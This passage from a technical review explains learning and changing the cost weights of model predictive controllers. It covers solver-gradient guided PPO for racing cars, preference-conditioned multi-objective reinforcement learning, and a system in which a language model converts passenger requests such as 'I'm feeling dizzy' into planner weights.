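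Software was an obstacle until recently. *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares the available solvers and reports that, apart from the one it presents, no package designed for optimal control could differentiate problems with inequality constraints. Zarrouki and colleagues use this new capability. Their solver runs in a real-time mode with very few iterations per control step, so the plan is only approximately optimal and its derivative is also approximate.

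### What happens when the model is wrong

Solver gradients describe the controller's predictions. Suppose the real system reacts twice as strongly as the controller assumes, so that the next state is 1 + 2u instead of 1 + u, and performance is measured by the squared error after one step. With r = 1 the controller applies −0.5, which brings the real system exactly to its target, so no other value of r could give a smaller error.

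Following the solver gradient would still lower r, because the controller predicts an error of 0.5 and a lower r would reduce that predicted error. At r = 0.5, the input is −0.667 and the real system overshoots by 0.333. At r = 0, it overshoots by 1 and ends up as far from the target as it started.

Measuring the results would reveal the problem, but only after many runs. The real squared error is 0 at r = 1 and 0.012 at r = 0.8. If each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, it takes about 130 runs at each setting to reduce the standard error of the difference to half the difference.

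A solver gradient based on a single plan also ignores how the weights affect later plans. *DiffTune-MPC* (2023) tunes fixed weights by following these effects from step to step. At each step, it calculates how the plan's first input depends on the weights and the current state, then passes the result to the next step. The resulting gradient covers a longer period but still relies on a model of the system.

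### Combining the two signals

Zarrouki and colleagues' solver-gradient guided reinforcement learning keeps the measured return as the objective and uses solver gradients only to help PPO find better weights sooner. Their most successful variant on Monza changes the size of PPO's steps:

1. For every decision in the training data, the solver supplies the gradient of the predicted loss with respect to the seven weights. The algorithm scales this gradient to length one, keeping only its direction. If the solver failed at that step, the gradient counts as zero.
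2. The algorithm works out which change in the network's parameters would move the output weights in that direction. Call the result g_S.
3. PPO computes its own gradient g_P from the measured returns.
4. The algorithm measures how well the two agree:

   ρ = (g_S · g_P)/‖g_P‖².

5. It multiplies PPO's step by

   α = 1 + λρ, limited to the range from 0 to α_max.

Here λ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose λ = 1 and the network has only two parameters, with g_P = (3, 4) and g_S = (1, 0.5). Then ρ = 5/25 = 0.2, and PPO's step becomes 20% larger. If g_S points the opposite way, the step becomes 20% smaller. Since α cannot be negative, the solver can stop a PPO step but cannot reverse it.

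The formula gives the solver more influence when PPO's gradient is small. If g_P shrinks to (0.3, 0.4) and g_S stays the same, ρ rises to 2 and the step triples, unless α_max limits it. This can help on a plateau, where PPO's noisy gradients average out to zero. Suppose half of them are +1 and half are −1. If the solver's direction is positive, scaling the positive gradients by 1.2 and the negative ones by 0.8 leaves an average of (1.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.2, so the network drifts in the solver's direction.

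The recorded scale factors fit this explanation. On Monza, α averaged 0.99 early in training and 0.94 near the peak, so the early steps were not larger overall. But α hit one of its limits in 53% of early updates, so the benefit seems to come from favouring some updates over others. Zarrouki and colleagues reduce λ during training so that it gradually returns to PPO. They present this analysis as an interpretation and do not prove that the method converges.

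The other three variants use the same solver gradient elsewhere in PPO. One adds a loss that pulls the controller's weights in the direction the gradient indicates, but only after decisions that turned out worse than expected. Another adds a bonus to the advantage when the weights move in that direction. The last gives the gradient to the critic as an extra input and doesn't change how the weight-setting network is updated.

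### The racing experiments

Zarrouki and colleagues tested the methods on two simulated cars, a Dallara AV-24 at Monza and a Super Formula EAV-24 at Yas Marina. They deliberately gave the controller a simpler vehicle model than the simulator's. The simulator computes the forces at each wheel and accounts for the sideways grip a tyre loses when it also brakes or accelerates. The controller's model combines the wheels of each axle and ignores that loss.

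They trained each method with ten random seeds, which set the network's starting values and the random choices during training. On Monza, PPO reached its best mean return, −62.29, after 1.215 million samples (one sample is one control step). The table shows how many samples each guided variant needed to pass PPO's best mean return.

| Use of the solver gradient | Samples, Monza | Saving, Monza | Saving, Yas Marina | Gain in best mean return, Monza |
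|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling PPO's steps | 486,000 | 60.0% | 70.6% | 33.2% |
| Extra loss after poor decisions | 567,000 | 53.3% | 70.6% | 20.4% |
| Bonus in the advantage | 567,000 | 53.3% | 47.1% | 14.1% |
| Extra input to the critic | 648,000 | 46.7% | 35.3% | 18.5% |

All four variants beat PPO on both cars, which is good evidence that the guidance helps in this setting. The exact percentages are less certain because twelve simulations ran in parallel and evaluations took place only once per run, or every 81,000 samples. The 70.6% saving means the guided variants passed PPO's best mean at the fifth evaluation instead of the seventeenth.

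In simulated driving time, 1.215 million samples amount to 6.75 hours and 486,000 to 2.7 hours. The saving matters little in a fast simulator, where the full PPO training of two million samples took 45 minutes on a 2022 laptop and a guided run of one million took 20. It would matter much more on a real car, but Zarrouki and colleagues consider exploration near the limits of grip too dangerous and costly there.

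### How strong is the human baseline?

A separate comparison on Monza uses one seed per method and 120 seconds of driving. It includes a controller with fixed weights tuned by a human expert and two networks trained on solver gradients alone.

| Method | Return | Training samples | Mean lateral error | Mean speed error | Peak jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert, fixed weights | −993.53 | none | 0.167 m | 0.40 m/s | 16.2 m/s³ |
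| Solver gradients, earlier version | −118.62 | 94,000 | 0.049 m | 0.25 m/s | 127.6 m/s³ |
| Solver gradients, improved version | −81.87 | 6,000 | 0.044 m | 0.22 m/s | 83.4 m/s³ |
| PPO | −38.31 | 1.94 million | 0.035 m | 0.14 m/s | 26.6 m/s³ |
| PPO with scaled steps | −33.17 | 810,000 | 0.034 m | 0.15 m/s | 42.6 m/s³ |

The expert's return is 26 times as bad as PPO's, but this ratio exaggerates the difference in driving. The expert's mean lateral error is about five times PPO's, and the performance loss squares that error. The expert's controller also has the lowest peak jerk in the table, which suggests that the expert put more weight on smoothness than the performance loss does. The networks trained for this loss, which also determines the ranking, but Zarrouki and colleagues do not say that the expert tuned the weights for it.

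A fairer baseline would be the best fixed weights that an automatic search could find for the same loss. Without it, we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from changing the weights while the controller runs and how much from choosing better values. In the group's 2024 search, the best compromise only matched an expert's tracking, which suggests that fixed weights may have limits, but that search used a different car and measure.

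One seed is also too few to rank the best methods. PPO's return of −38.31 here is far better than its ten-seed mean of −62.29, even allowing for the slightly shorter run. That difference of about 24 is much larger than the gap of about 5 between PPO and its guided version, so the ten-seed results are better evidence for guidance.

Solver gradients alone and PPO differ much more clearly. The improved solver-gradient network needed 6,000 samples, or two minutes of driving. PPO needed almost 11 hours, but its final return was less than half as bad. The mismatch between the models is one likely reason for PPO's better return. However, the solver-gradient method also evaluates only the next 2.6 seconds and does not explore, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of model error.

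### What the networks learned

Zarrouki and colleagues also tested the single-seed networks on two circuits they had not been trained on. At Laguna Seca, PPO scored −43.73, the guided variants scored between −41.48 and −37.89, and solver gradients alone scored −120.59. At Suzuka, PPO scored −85.81, the guided variants scored between −85.25 and −73.52, and solver gradients alone scored −194.15. The weights therefore suit more than one circuit, though the car and the type of reference line stayed the same.

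Retraining the networks without some of their inputs shows that they use both the preview and the error history. PPO's return on Monza fell from −38.31 to −74.07 without the preview and to −81.58 without the error history. The return of the network trained on solver gradients worsened by only 15% without the history. This makes sense because its training signal comes from the model's predictions, which does little to teach it to correct errors the model does not predict.

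In the solver-gradient network, the weight on speed error rises and falls with the target speed (correlation 0.98). PPO keeps the weights on lateral error and longitudinal acceleration high for most of the lap and briefly raises those on jerk, steering rate and speed around braking and turning. Its weights on jerk and speed rise and fall together (correlation 0.98), while those on speed and lateral error move in opposite directions (−0.97).

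The network sets seven weights, but much of its behaviour resembles adjusting a single trade-off between smooth driving and accurate lateral tracking. A simple rule based on the upcoming speed and curvature might achieve much of the same effect. The published comparison doesn't include such a rule, so it doesn't show how much a neural network adds beyond that.

### Changing roads and limited vision

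In *AD-MPCC*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used solver gradients to tune a racing controller's three weights, which apply to deviation from the centreline, lag behind a moving reference point, and progress. For each situation, they searched for the weights that gave the best simulated result over five seconds. Computing one gradient requires solving the MPC problem 100 times, which takes two seconds at about 20 milliseconds per solution. The controller has to act every 50 milliseconds, so they computed 15,992 examples in advance and trained a set of decision trees to reproduce the weights. The complete controller then needed 24 milliseconds per step.

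On a simulated track with uniform grip, the learned weights cut the average lap time from 75.57 to 64.08 seconds. The fixed weights are again a weak baseline, because the measure used to learn the weights gives progress 160 times as much weight, relative to deviation from the centreline, as the fixed weights do. Nguyen and colleagues do not report a lap with fixed weights tuned for that measure.

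Their test on a track with changing grip is more informative. They compared four controllers over one lap:

- The controller with fixed weights and a fixed tyre model crashed.
- The controller that only updated its tyre model crashed.
- The controller that only adapted its weights crashed.
- The controller that did both finished in 74.9 seconds.

All three crashes happened at the first slippery stretch. Changing the weights could not compensate for a tyre model that overestimated the grip, because every plan the controller considered relied on that overestimate. An accurate model was also not enough with the fixed weights tested, though more cautious fixed weights might have worked.

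*VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to help one controller imitate a better one, instead of training it to maximise a return. The better controller, the teacher, is an MPC controller with a long horizon and perfect knowledge of the track. The student has a short horizon and a noisy, partly blocked camera view. The network outputs separate cost parameters for each step of the student's horizon, and training makes the student's plan as similar as possible to the teacher's. The parameters thus make up for the short horizon, much as lowering the weight on effort did for the one-step controller in the one-dimensional example.

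The network has a memory, so it can use information about parts of the track that have left the camera's view. On tracks not seen in training, the student came close to the teacher's lap times with over 90% less computation per step. Trisovic and colleagues tested the student in simulation and on hardware. This training needs no separate performance measure, but the student learns whatever trade-off is in the teacher's objective function.

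### Learned weights on full-size cars

Weights-varying MPC has run on the full-size racing cars, but with a rule-based policy setting the weights instead of a learned network. The cars raced at Yas Marina and Modena in April and June 2025 with the same controller and architecture. The races show that the controller can work with changing weights on a real car. They did not use the networks from the 2026 experiments, and Zarrouki and colleagues list testing those networks on the full-size cars as future work.

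*RL-MPC* (2023) describes a network that steered an ordinary full-size car by setting the weights of its steering controller. The network was trained with PPO in simulation on a single path. In simulation on the Isuzu test track, it reduced the average lateral error from 0.404 to 0.301 metres compared with hand-tuned fixed weights, but the average change in steering angle between steps rose from 0.384 to 0.405 degrees. On the three other maps, the errors were also smaller and the steering slightly rougher. The network may therefore have chosen a different compromise between accuracy and smoothness, one that other fixed weights could also have reached.

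On a real Lincoln MKZ, lateral errors were larger and steering was more aggressive than in simulation. The paper suggests software delays and errors in the vehicle model as causes. It claims considerably better tracking in the on-board tests too, but reports no run with fixed weights on the car, so the claim has no direct support.

### A fixed preference behind changing weights

The network changes the weights in the controller's cost 50 times a second, but the four weights a₁ to a₄ in the performance loss stay fixed. It therefore learns which controller weights best achieve one compromise between tracking and smoothness in each situation. If a passenger asked for a gentler ride, the network would still set the weights for that same compromise.

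## Can one policy be trained to follow any weights it is given?

A passenger may want a gentle ride today and a fast one tomorrow, so the controller needs to take the preference as an input. A preference-conditioned policy is a single neural network that takes the current state and a weight vector and outputs an action, such as a steering command. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, writes it as π(a | s, w), the probability of action a in state s under weights w. The network's parameters are the same for every w. The weights can come from a user, a rule or another learned model.

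### Why a policy trained for one weighting fails

An ordinary policy doesn't respond to new weights after training. If the delivery robot was trained with a weight of 0.7 on time and the operator later lowers that weight to 0.3, the robot still takes route A, whose weighted cost is now 6.6, even though route C's is 3.4.

Storing a separate cost estimate for each objective helps, but it isn't enough. On the trip with two legs, each leg has a cost of (0.5, 4.5) by road or (4.5, 0.5) by path, and switching between them adds (1, 1). A robot trained with a weight of 0.7 on time estimates a total of (1, 9) if it starts on the road and (6, 6) if it starts on the path, because it would switch from the path to the road halfway. When the weight is lowered to 0.4, these estimates give 5.8 for the road and 6 for the path, so the robot starts on the road, even though staying on the path throughout would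 give only 4.2. The old estimate for the path includes a switch that the robot wouldn't make under the new weights.

Sriraam Natarajan and Prasad Tadepalli introduced this problem as the dynamic-weights setting in 2005. Their method saved each finished policy. When the weights changed, it resumed learning from the saved policy that scored best under the new weights. It worked for problems small enough for every state to be listed in a table.

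### The conditioned network of 2019

Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to neural networks. In their test problem, Minecart, a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel, and the weights represent changing prices. Their conditioned network learns Q-values. A Q-value is the return expected from taking an action now and following the best policy afterwards. The agent repeats these steps:

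1. The network extracts features from an image of the scene and combines them with the current weights w.
2. For each action it outputs a vector Q(s, a; w), with one expected return per objective.
3. The agent takes the action with the largest w · Q, or occasionally a random action to explore.
4. It stores the state, the action, the reward vector and the next state in a replay buffer.
5. It draws past experiences from the buffer and trains on each one under two weight vectors, the current one and a random one from the past.

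For weights w, the network's output should move towards the target

y(w) = r + γ Q⁻(s′, a*; w), where a* is the action with the largest w · Q(s′, a; w).

Here r is the reward vector, s′ the next state and γ the discount on later rewards. Q⁻ is an older copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting too quickly. The loss averages the errors under the two weight vectors.

The agent can replay an experience under different weights because the reward vector does not depend on them. In the two-leg trip, the robot records penalties of (4.5, 0.5) for starting on the path. With a weight of 0.7 on time, the best continuation adds (1.5, 5.5), for a target of (6, 6). With a weight of 0.4, it adds (4.5, 0.5), for a target of (9, 1). The same experience can train the network on both targets. Training under the current weights helps the agent adapt quickly, and training under past weights keeps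 it from forgetting.

An ordinary buffer discards the oldest experiences first, so a long period of high fuel prices fills it with similar trips. Abels et al. added a second buffer that keeps whole episodes, chosen to make their returns as varied as possible. They measured average regret over training, where regret is the gap between the best possible weighted return and the actual one.

| Network on Minecart | Abrupt changes, ordinary buffer | Abrupt changes, diverse buffer | Gradual changes, ordinary buffer |
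|---|---|---|---|
| One network without weights as an input | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.398 |
| Separate networks | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.718 |
| Conditioned, current and past weights | 0.253 | 0.180 | 0.222 |
| Conditioned, current weights only | 0.347 | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| Conditioned, past weights only | 0.288 | 0.220 | 0.278 |

The weights changed either abruptly, every 50,000 steps, or gradually, over ten episodes. Separate networks did badly with gradual changes because none had time to learn before the weights changed again. Abels and colleagues conclude that their network dominates all the others, which is slightly too strong, because training under the current weights alone worked just as well for gradual changes. With abrupt changes and the diverse buffer, separate networks also caught up by the last 250,000 steps, with a regret of 0.063 against 0.068.

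### How training has changed since

Many newer systems use PPO instead of Q-learning. According to *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), training typically draws a new random weight vector for each episode. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) uses a critic that predicts one return per objective. It divides each objective's advantage by the typical spread of that objective's returns before applying the weights, so an objective in large units does not dominate. PPO learns from fresh episodes, so it needs no replay buffer but cannot reuse old experience under new weights.

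When one network is trained for many preferences, an update that makes the robot faster may undo one that saves energy, and the network may behave much the same way for all weights. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a training term that pushes behaviours apart in proportion to the difference in preferences. It reports better results than sets of separate policies on its simulated control tasks, with up to 99% fewer parameters.

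### Hypervolume

Comparing such methods requires a score for a whole set of trade-offs, usually hypervolume. Hypervolume is the size of the region between a fixed reference point and the outcomes, made up of all points that at least one outcome equals or beats on every objective. With two objectives, it is an area.

Suppose a policy produces three outcomes under different weights, with scores for speed and economy of (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4), where higher is better. The reference point is (0, 0). Each outcome covers a rectangle, and together the rectangles cover

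1 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 11.

Without the middle outcome, the area is 7. Adding an outcome at (2, 2) to the original set doesn't change the area, since (3, 3) is better on both objectives. The area also depends on the reference point. Moving it to (1, 1) leaves an area of 4, all of it from the middle outcome.

Hypervolume depends only on the set of outcomes a policy produces, not on which weights led to each one. A policy that drove economically when asked for speed and fast when asked for economy would have the same three outcomes and the same area of 11. Expected utility, the average weighted return over random weights, does depend on whether the policy follows its weights. On Minecart, Terekhov and Gulcehre's best network had a higher hypervolume than an earlier Q-learning method (133 against 105) but a lower expected utility (0.27 against 0.34).

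### Separate policies, one network or generated policies

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) arranges the designs by how many parameters the policies share. Separate policies share none, some designs share certain layers of a network, and a conditioned network shares all its parameters. Sharing can speed up learning, but training for one preference may erase what the network learned for another.

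Separate policies are sensible if only a few are needed. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) defines the convex coverage set as the smallest set that contains an optimal policy for every weighting. The delivery robot needs two policies, one for A and one for C, and Minecart needs seven. Continuous control can require far more. One earlier method stored over 1,000 policies for a simulated hopping robot with three objectives.

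Hyper-MORL, which Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) present in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, generates a policy for each weight vector. A second network, called a hypernetwork, outputs the policy's parameters:

θ(w) = b + M f(w).

Here b holds the parameters of a base policy, f(w) converts the weights w into ten numbers, and the matrix M determines how those numbers shift each parameter. For a walking robot whose policy has 11,150 parameters, b and M together have 122,650, the same number as 11 separate policies.

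The first 15% of training improves only the base policy, with equal weights. Each later round draws six random weight vectors, or 15 when there are three objectives, and generates and runs a policy for each. It then updates b, M and f using the average of the gradients from these policies.

Shu and his co-authors compared Hyper-MORL with PG-MORL, which keeps separate policies, and PD-MORL, which trains a conditioned network. The table gives the average hypervolume over nine runs, in millions, for five of the seven simulated robot tasks.

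| Task | Hyper-MORL | PG-MORL | PD-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5.53 | 5.75 | 5.89 |
| Walker | 5.37 | 4.41 | 5.08 |
| Ant | 7.49 | 5.79 | 7.05 |
| Hopper, two objectives | 20.5 | 19.6 | 5.84 |
| Humanoid | 43.2 | 46.9 | 16.6 |

Of the seven tasks, Hyper-MORL was best on four, PD-MORL on two and PG-MORL on one. PD-MORL's low scores are partly due to shorter training. On Humanoid, it trained for 10 million steps, compared with 120 million for the others, but took about four days while they took less than one. The comparison therefore favours Hyper-MORL more clearly on computing time than on the amount of experience it needs.

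The best way to feed weights into a network also depends on the task. Terekhov and Gulcehre tested one design that blends a separate first layer for each objective, another that multiplies features of the state by features of the weights, and a third that uses a small hypernetwork to generate only the last layer. On Minecart, the blended layers did best, with a hypervolume of 133, compared with 98 for the hypernetwork and 84 for the multiplying design. On a robot arm, the multiplying design did best, with 33 million, compared with 26 million for the blended layers and 25 million for the hypernetwork.

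### GraphAllocBench

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more varied test. An agent distributes a city's resources by adding or removing one unit of production at a time, and the weights determine which objectives matter. The 19 problems include some with non-convex fronts and rewards that stay at zero until production passes a threshold.

It adds two scores to hypervolume. The first is the share of a policy's outcomes that none of its other outcomes dominates. The second, the ordering score, measures how consistently an objective rises as its weight increases from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means it always rises, and 0.5 means there is no relation on average.

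Jiang and colleagues compared four methods on 16 of the problems, with five seeds each. The best two were Pareto set learning and their own PPO policy trained with a smooth version of the Chebyshev scalarisation. The table gives hypervolume as a fraction of the best possible value.

| Problem | Method | Hypervolume | Non-dominated share | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: two objectives, smooth convex front | PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
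| | Pareto set learning | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1c: two objectives, non-convex front | PPO | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| | Pareto set learning | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 3b: five objectives, non-convex front | PPO | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| | Pareto set learning | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 5c: randomly generated | PPO | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | Pareto set learning | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

Pareto set learning had the highest hypervolume on 10 of the 16 problems, but that may not help a user. On problem 5c, its hypervolume was slightly higher than PPO's, yet other weights gave outcomes that dominated about 73% of its results. It also followed the weights much less reliably than PPO did.

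Jiang and colleagues report that smooth Chebyshev scalarisation was the most robust of the formulas they tried on highly non-convex fronts. They give no figures for that comparison, and their table compares whole methods, so it doesn't show the effect of the formula alone. Even with smooth Chebyshev scalarisation, PPO covered less than a third of the possible hypervolume on problems 1c and 3b. On 1c, the policy often produced too little to reach the threshold, so it used up resources without earning a reward.

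The benchmark also suits this formula better than driving would, because it scores the final allocation. A car's energy use and discomfort add up over the trip, and standard reinforcement learning struggles with a maximum of accumulated totals.

### Does behaviour change smoothly with the weights?

With a weighted sum, the delivery robot jumps from C to A as the weight on time passes 0.5. On HalfCheetah, Hyper-MORL also produced clearly different policies for two similar weight vectors. Shu and colleagues attribute this to flat and concave parts of the front. Stochastic policies can in theory remove the concave parts, but flat parts still cause jumps.

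In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) prove that smooth Chebyshev scalarisation avoids such jumps in problems with finitely many states and actions. Each weight vector has exactly one best set of average returns, and a change in the weights changes those returns by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The proof requires conditions that keep the weights away from the edges of their range.

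The delivery robot shows why this is possible. Let it choose at random between A and C, taking A on a share p of trips. Its average costs are 9 − 8p for time and 1 + 8p for risk. The ordinary weighted maximum, measured from the ideal point (1, 1), is lowest when

w · 8(1 − p) = (1 − w) · 8p, which gives p = w.

Raising the weight on time from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore lowers the average time cost by only 0.16 instead of 8. Each trip is still either A or C. The proof also describes the optimal policy, which a neural network may fail to learn.

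Experiments on robots are encouraging but limited. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) trained a humanoid to balance following speed commands against yielding to pushes. The paper reports a smooth trade-off and no falls across 21 settings, which raised the weight on following commands from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and lowered the weight on yielding to match.

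*PROMO* (2026) tested a four-legged robot in simulation under 100 sets of weights for objectives such as tracking, stability and energy use. The average correlation between a weight and its objective was 0.843, so behaviour mostly changed in the intended direction. For 67 of the 100 sets, no other set did at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. For the other 33, another set did, so the user would have got a result they preferred by entering different weights. Some of these improvements may be tiny, because the test counts any difference.

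A policy can achieve better coverage while following the weights less closely. On the largest problems in GraphAllocBench, with 100 demands and 100 resources, Jiang and his co-authors replaced PPO's ordinary network with one designed for graphs. On problem 6c, the new network found much better allocations, raising the hypervolume from 7.9 to 33.7 million, but the ordering score fell from 0.82 to 0.54, which means its response to the weights was barely better than random.

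### Weights rarely seen in training

Drawing weights uniformly at random leaves extreme preferences underrepresented. With n objectives whose weights add up to 1, the chance that a given weight exceeds x is

(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹.

If training weights are drawn uniformly from all combinations that sum to one, a given objective's weight exceeds 0.9 in 10% of episodes with two objectives, 1% with three and 0.01% with five. With five objectives, comfort would therefore have a weight above 0.9 in only about ten of 100,000 training episodes. A passenger who asks for comfort above all else is relying on the network to generalise from other weights. A designer can draw extreme weights more often, but this leaves fewer episodes for training on balanced ones.

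In one test the network did generalise. Jiang and colleagues trained a policy on a simple problem with 20 objectives, and it reached an ordering score of 0.89 after a million steps. A given weight exceeds 0.5 about once in 524,000 draws, so the policy had almost no practice with the upper half of the range tested. But each objective depended on its own product and always rose with it, so the result is weak evidence that a policy would generalise on harder problems.

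Extreme weights caused problems even in Deep Sea Treasure, a simple environment where a submarine trades fuel for treasure. Some of Terekhov and Gulcehre's policies gave poor outcomes there when the weight on fuel was close to zero. This is partly due to the weights themselves, since a policy trained with almost no penalty for using fuel gets almost no reward for saving it.

The training method can narrow the range further. Hindsight relabelling replaces the weights requested for an episode with the trade-off the agent achieved. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a hopping robot that falls after a few dozen steps. Relabelling substitutes the same narrow trade-off whatever weights were requested, so after many such episodes the critic has learned from a small cluster of weights instead of the full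 range.

Changing the weights during an episode can also put the policy in unfamiliar situations. A policy that always drives gently under comfort-first weights has little experience of entering a bend at high speed, but it would have to do so if the weights switched from speed to comfort just before the bend. Training with weights that change during episodes would cover such cases.

These changes are routine when another model sets the weights. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts a walking robot's weights online, although the robot cannot observe its load directly. The paper also describes AMOR, an earlier system for animated characters, in which one policy adjusts the objective weights of an already trained preference-conditioned controller. AMOR divides the work as weights-varying MPC does, except that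 its controller is a learned policy instead of an optimiser.

### What the policy lacks compared with MPC

An MPC controller needs no training examples for the weights it receives, and its hard constraints apply under any weights. A preference-conditioned policy is usually much faster because it only evaluates a network, but it has no explicit constraints unless a designer adds them. If avoiding collisions is one of the weighted objectives, a user who puts all the weight on speed removes the penalty for collisions.

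*PCHC* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, reduces this risk by keeping the rewards for the basic task separate from the user's preferences. The user's weights apply only to the other objectives, so no choice of weights can turn off the task rewards. But these rewards only shape the policy during training and do not check an action before the robot carries it out.

Some limits are easy to add afterwards, such as capping a steering command at the largest angle the car allows. Keeping a safe distance is harder, because whether a command is acceptable depends on where the car and the objects around it will be several seconds later. Checking that requires a prediction, which an MPC controller already makes at every step.

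## How do language models and passenger feedback become weights?

Few passengers could choose a weight for steering rate, but they can say that they feel sick or are late, and a language model can translate that into weights. An early example is LanguageMPC (Sha et al., 2023), which used a language model to turn requests such as "I am in a hurry" into weights for an MPC controller, according to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025). Another approach infers the weights from how a passenger felt during earlier rides.

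### From "I'm feeling dizzy" to six scores

Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, present a system from Delft University of Technology for a simulated car in traffic. Its language model is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model runs only when the passenger makes a request or the car enters a new situation. If the passenger says "I'm feeling dizzy", the system works as follows:

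1. The software sends the model a prompt that explains six cost terms in plain words and gives a few rules, such as lowering the steering penalties when the car needs to steer fast. The prompt also contains the traffic situation, the current settings and the request.
2. The model writes a paragraph about what the passenger wants and how the cost terms could achieve it.
3. It gives each term a whole-number score of up to 10 and sets a target speed in m/s.
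4. It describes the change without technical terms. For this request, it promised gentler turns and no sudden acceleration or braking.
5. The passenger accepts the description or objects to it. An objection goes back to the model with the whole conversation, and the model proposes new scores.
6. After the passenger accepts, the software converts the scores into weights and passes them to the planner, which replans every 0.1 seconds.

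The model gives scores instead of weights because language models tend to be better at ranking things than at choosing precise decimals.

### Raising one score lowers the other weights

The software divides each score λᵢ by the mean of all six scores and multiplies the result by a nominal weight ω̂ᵢ that an expert tuned by hand:

ωᵢ = ω̂ᵢ · λᵢ / mean(λ).

The scores for the dizzy passenger add up to 35, so their mean is 5.83.

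| Cost term | Nominal weight | Score | Multiplier | Weight used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed error | 2.2 | 5 | 0.86 | 1.89 |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 7 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Steering rate | 0.1 | 7 | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| Steering angle | 2.0 | 6 | 1.03 | 2.06 |
| Distance from path | 300 | 5 | 0.86 | 257 |
| Collision probability | 100 | 5 | 0.86 | 86 |

The multipliers always add up to six, so raising the score for one term lowers the weights on all the others, and giving every term a 10 has the same effect as giving every term a 5. If the model raised the collision score from 5 to 10, the mean score would rise to 6.67. The weight on collision probability would go from 86 to 150, and the other five weights would fall by 12.5%. The weight on acceleration, which the dizzy passenger cares about, would drop from 0.60 to 0.53.

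The same score can therefore produce different weights. The collision score was also 5 for "We are very late, please be quick", but the comfort scores were so low that the collision weight was 115, higher than the dizzy passenger's.

This doesn't make the hurried ride more cautious, because the target speed is not part of the normalisation. The model set the target to 20 m/s for the hurried passenger, compared with 10 m/s after a request to drive normally. If the speed penalty is the squared difference from the target, a car moving at 3.5 m/s in traffic gains about 2.5 times as much from a small increase in speed when the target is 20 m/s. Together with the higher speed score, this makes extra speed about four times as valuable as under the normal settings. The collision weight rises by only 23%, so relative to the value of extra speed, it falls to about a third of its normal level.

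### The sampling planner and its two collision penalties

The planner uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a form of MPC that searches by random sampling. In each cycle, it generates many random variations of its previous plan, simulates each one and adds up its cost Sₖ. It then averages all the variations, giving each a share proportional to

exp(−(Sₖ − S_min)/β),

where S_min is the lowest cost and β, called the temperature, controls how strongly the average favours cheap plans. The car carries out the first command of the averaged plan.

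Suppose three variations have costs of 10, 11 and 14 and begin with steering angles of 2, 4 and 8 degrees. With β = 1, their shares are 72%, 27% and 1%, and the car steers 2.6 degrees. If every cost were ten times as large, the lowest-cost variation would get a share of almost 100% and the car would steer 2.0 degrees. An exact optimiser would choose the same plan in both cases, but MPPI's result also depends on the overall size of the weights. Dividing the scores by their mean keeps that size within a suitable range.

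The collision cost has two parts:

C_risk = ω_soft · P + ω_hard · [1 if P is above 0.05, otherwise 0].

P is the estimated probability of hitting any of the surrounding vehicles. If two vehicles each pose a 3% risk, P = 1 − 0.97² = 5.9%, which is above the threshold. The language model can change ω_soft, so the penalty for a 4% risk is 3.4 under the dizzy passenger's settings and 4.6 under the hurried passenger's. It cannot change ω_hard, a very large fixed penalty for exceeding the threshold.

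Both parts are costs, so they give weaker assurance than a hard constraint. *Hey Robot!* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) had used the same kind of scores for a mobile robot, but with hard constraints on collisions. The language model could rewrite the cost function without changing those constraints.

### What the requests changed

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested eight requests in a simulated lane merge. The requests came in pairs, with the second continuing the same conversation.

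| Request | Target speed | Average speed | Average acceleration | Merge time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy." | 10 m/s | 3.33 m/s | 0.25 m/s² | 10.2 s |
| Then: "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally." | 10 m/s | 3.50 m/s | 0.22 m/s² | 10.0 s |
| "I am running super late, be super fast." | 15 m/s | 3.53 m/s | 0.27 m/s² | 10.0 s |
| Then: "Keep it safe though, there is a lot of traffic." | 15 m/s | 3.48 m/s | 0.24 m/s² | 10.1 s |
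| "Be conservative." | 10 m/s | 3.14 m/s | 0.28 m/s² | 10.4 s |
| Then: "But don't be too slow." | 10 m/s | 3.26 m/s | 0.22 m/s² | 10.3 s |
| "I am running late." | 15 m/s | 3.53 m/s | 0.24 m/s² | 10.0 s |
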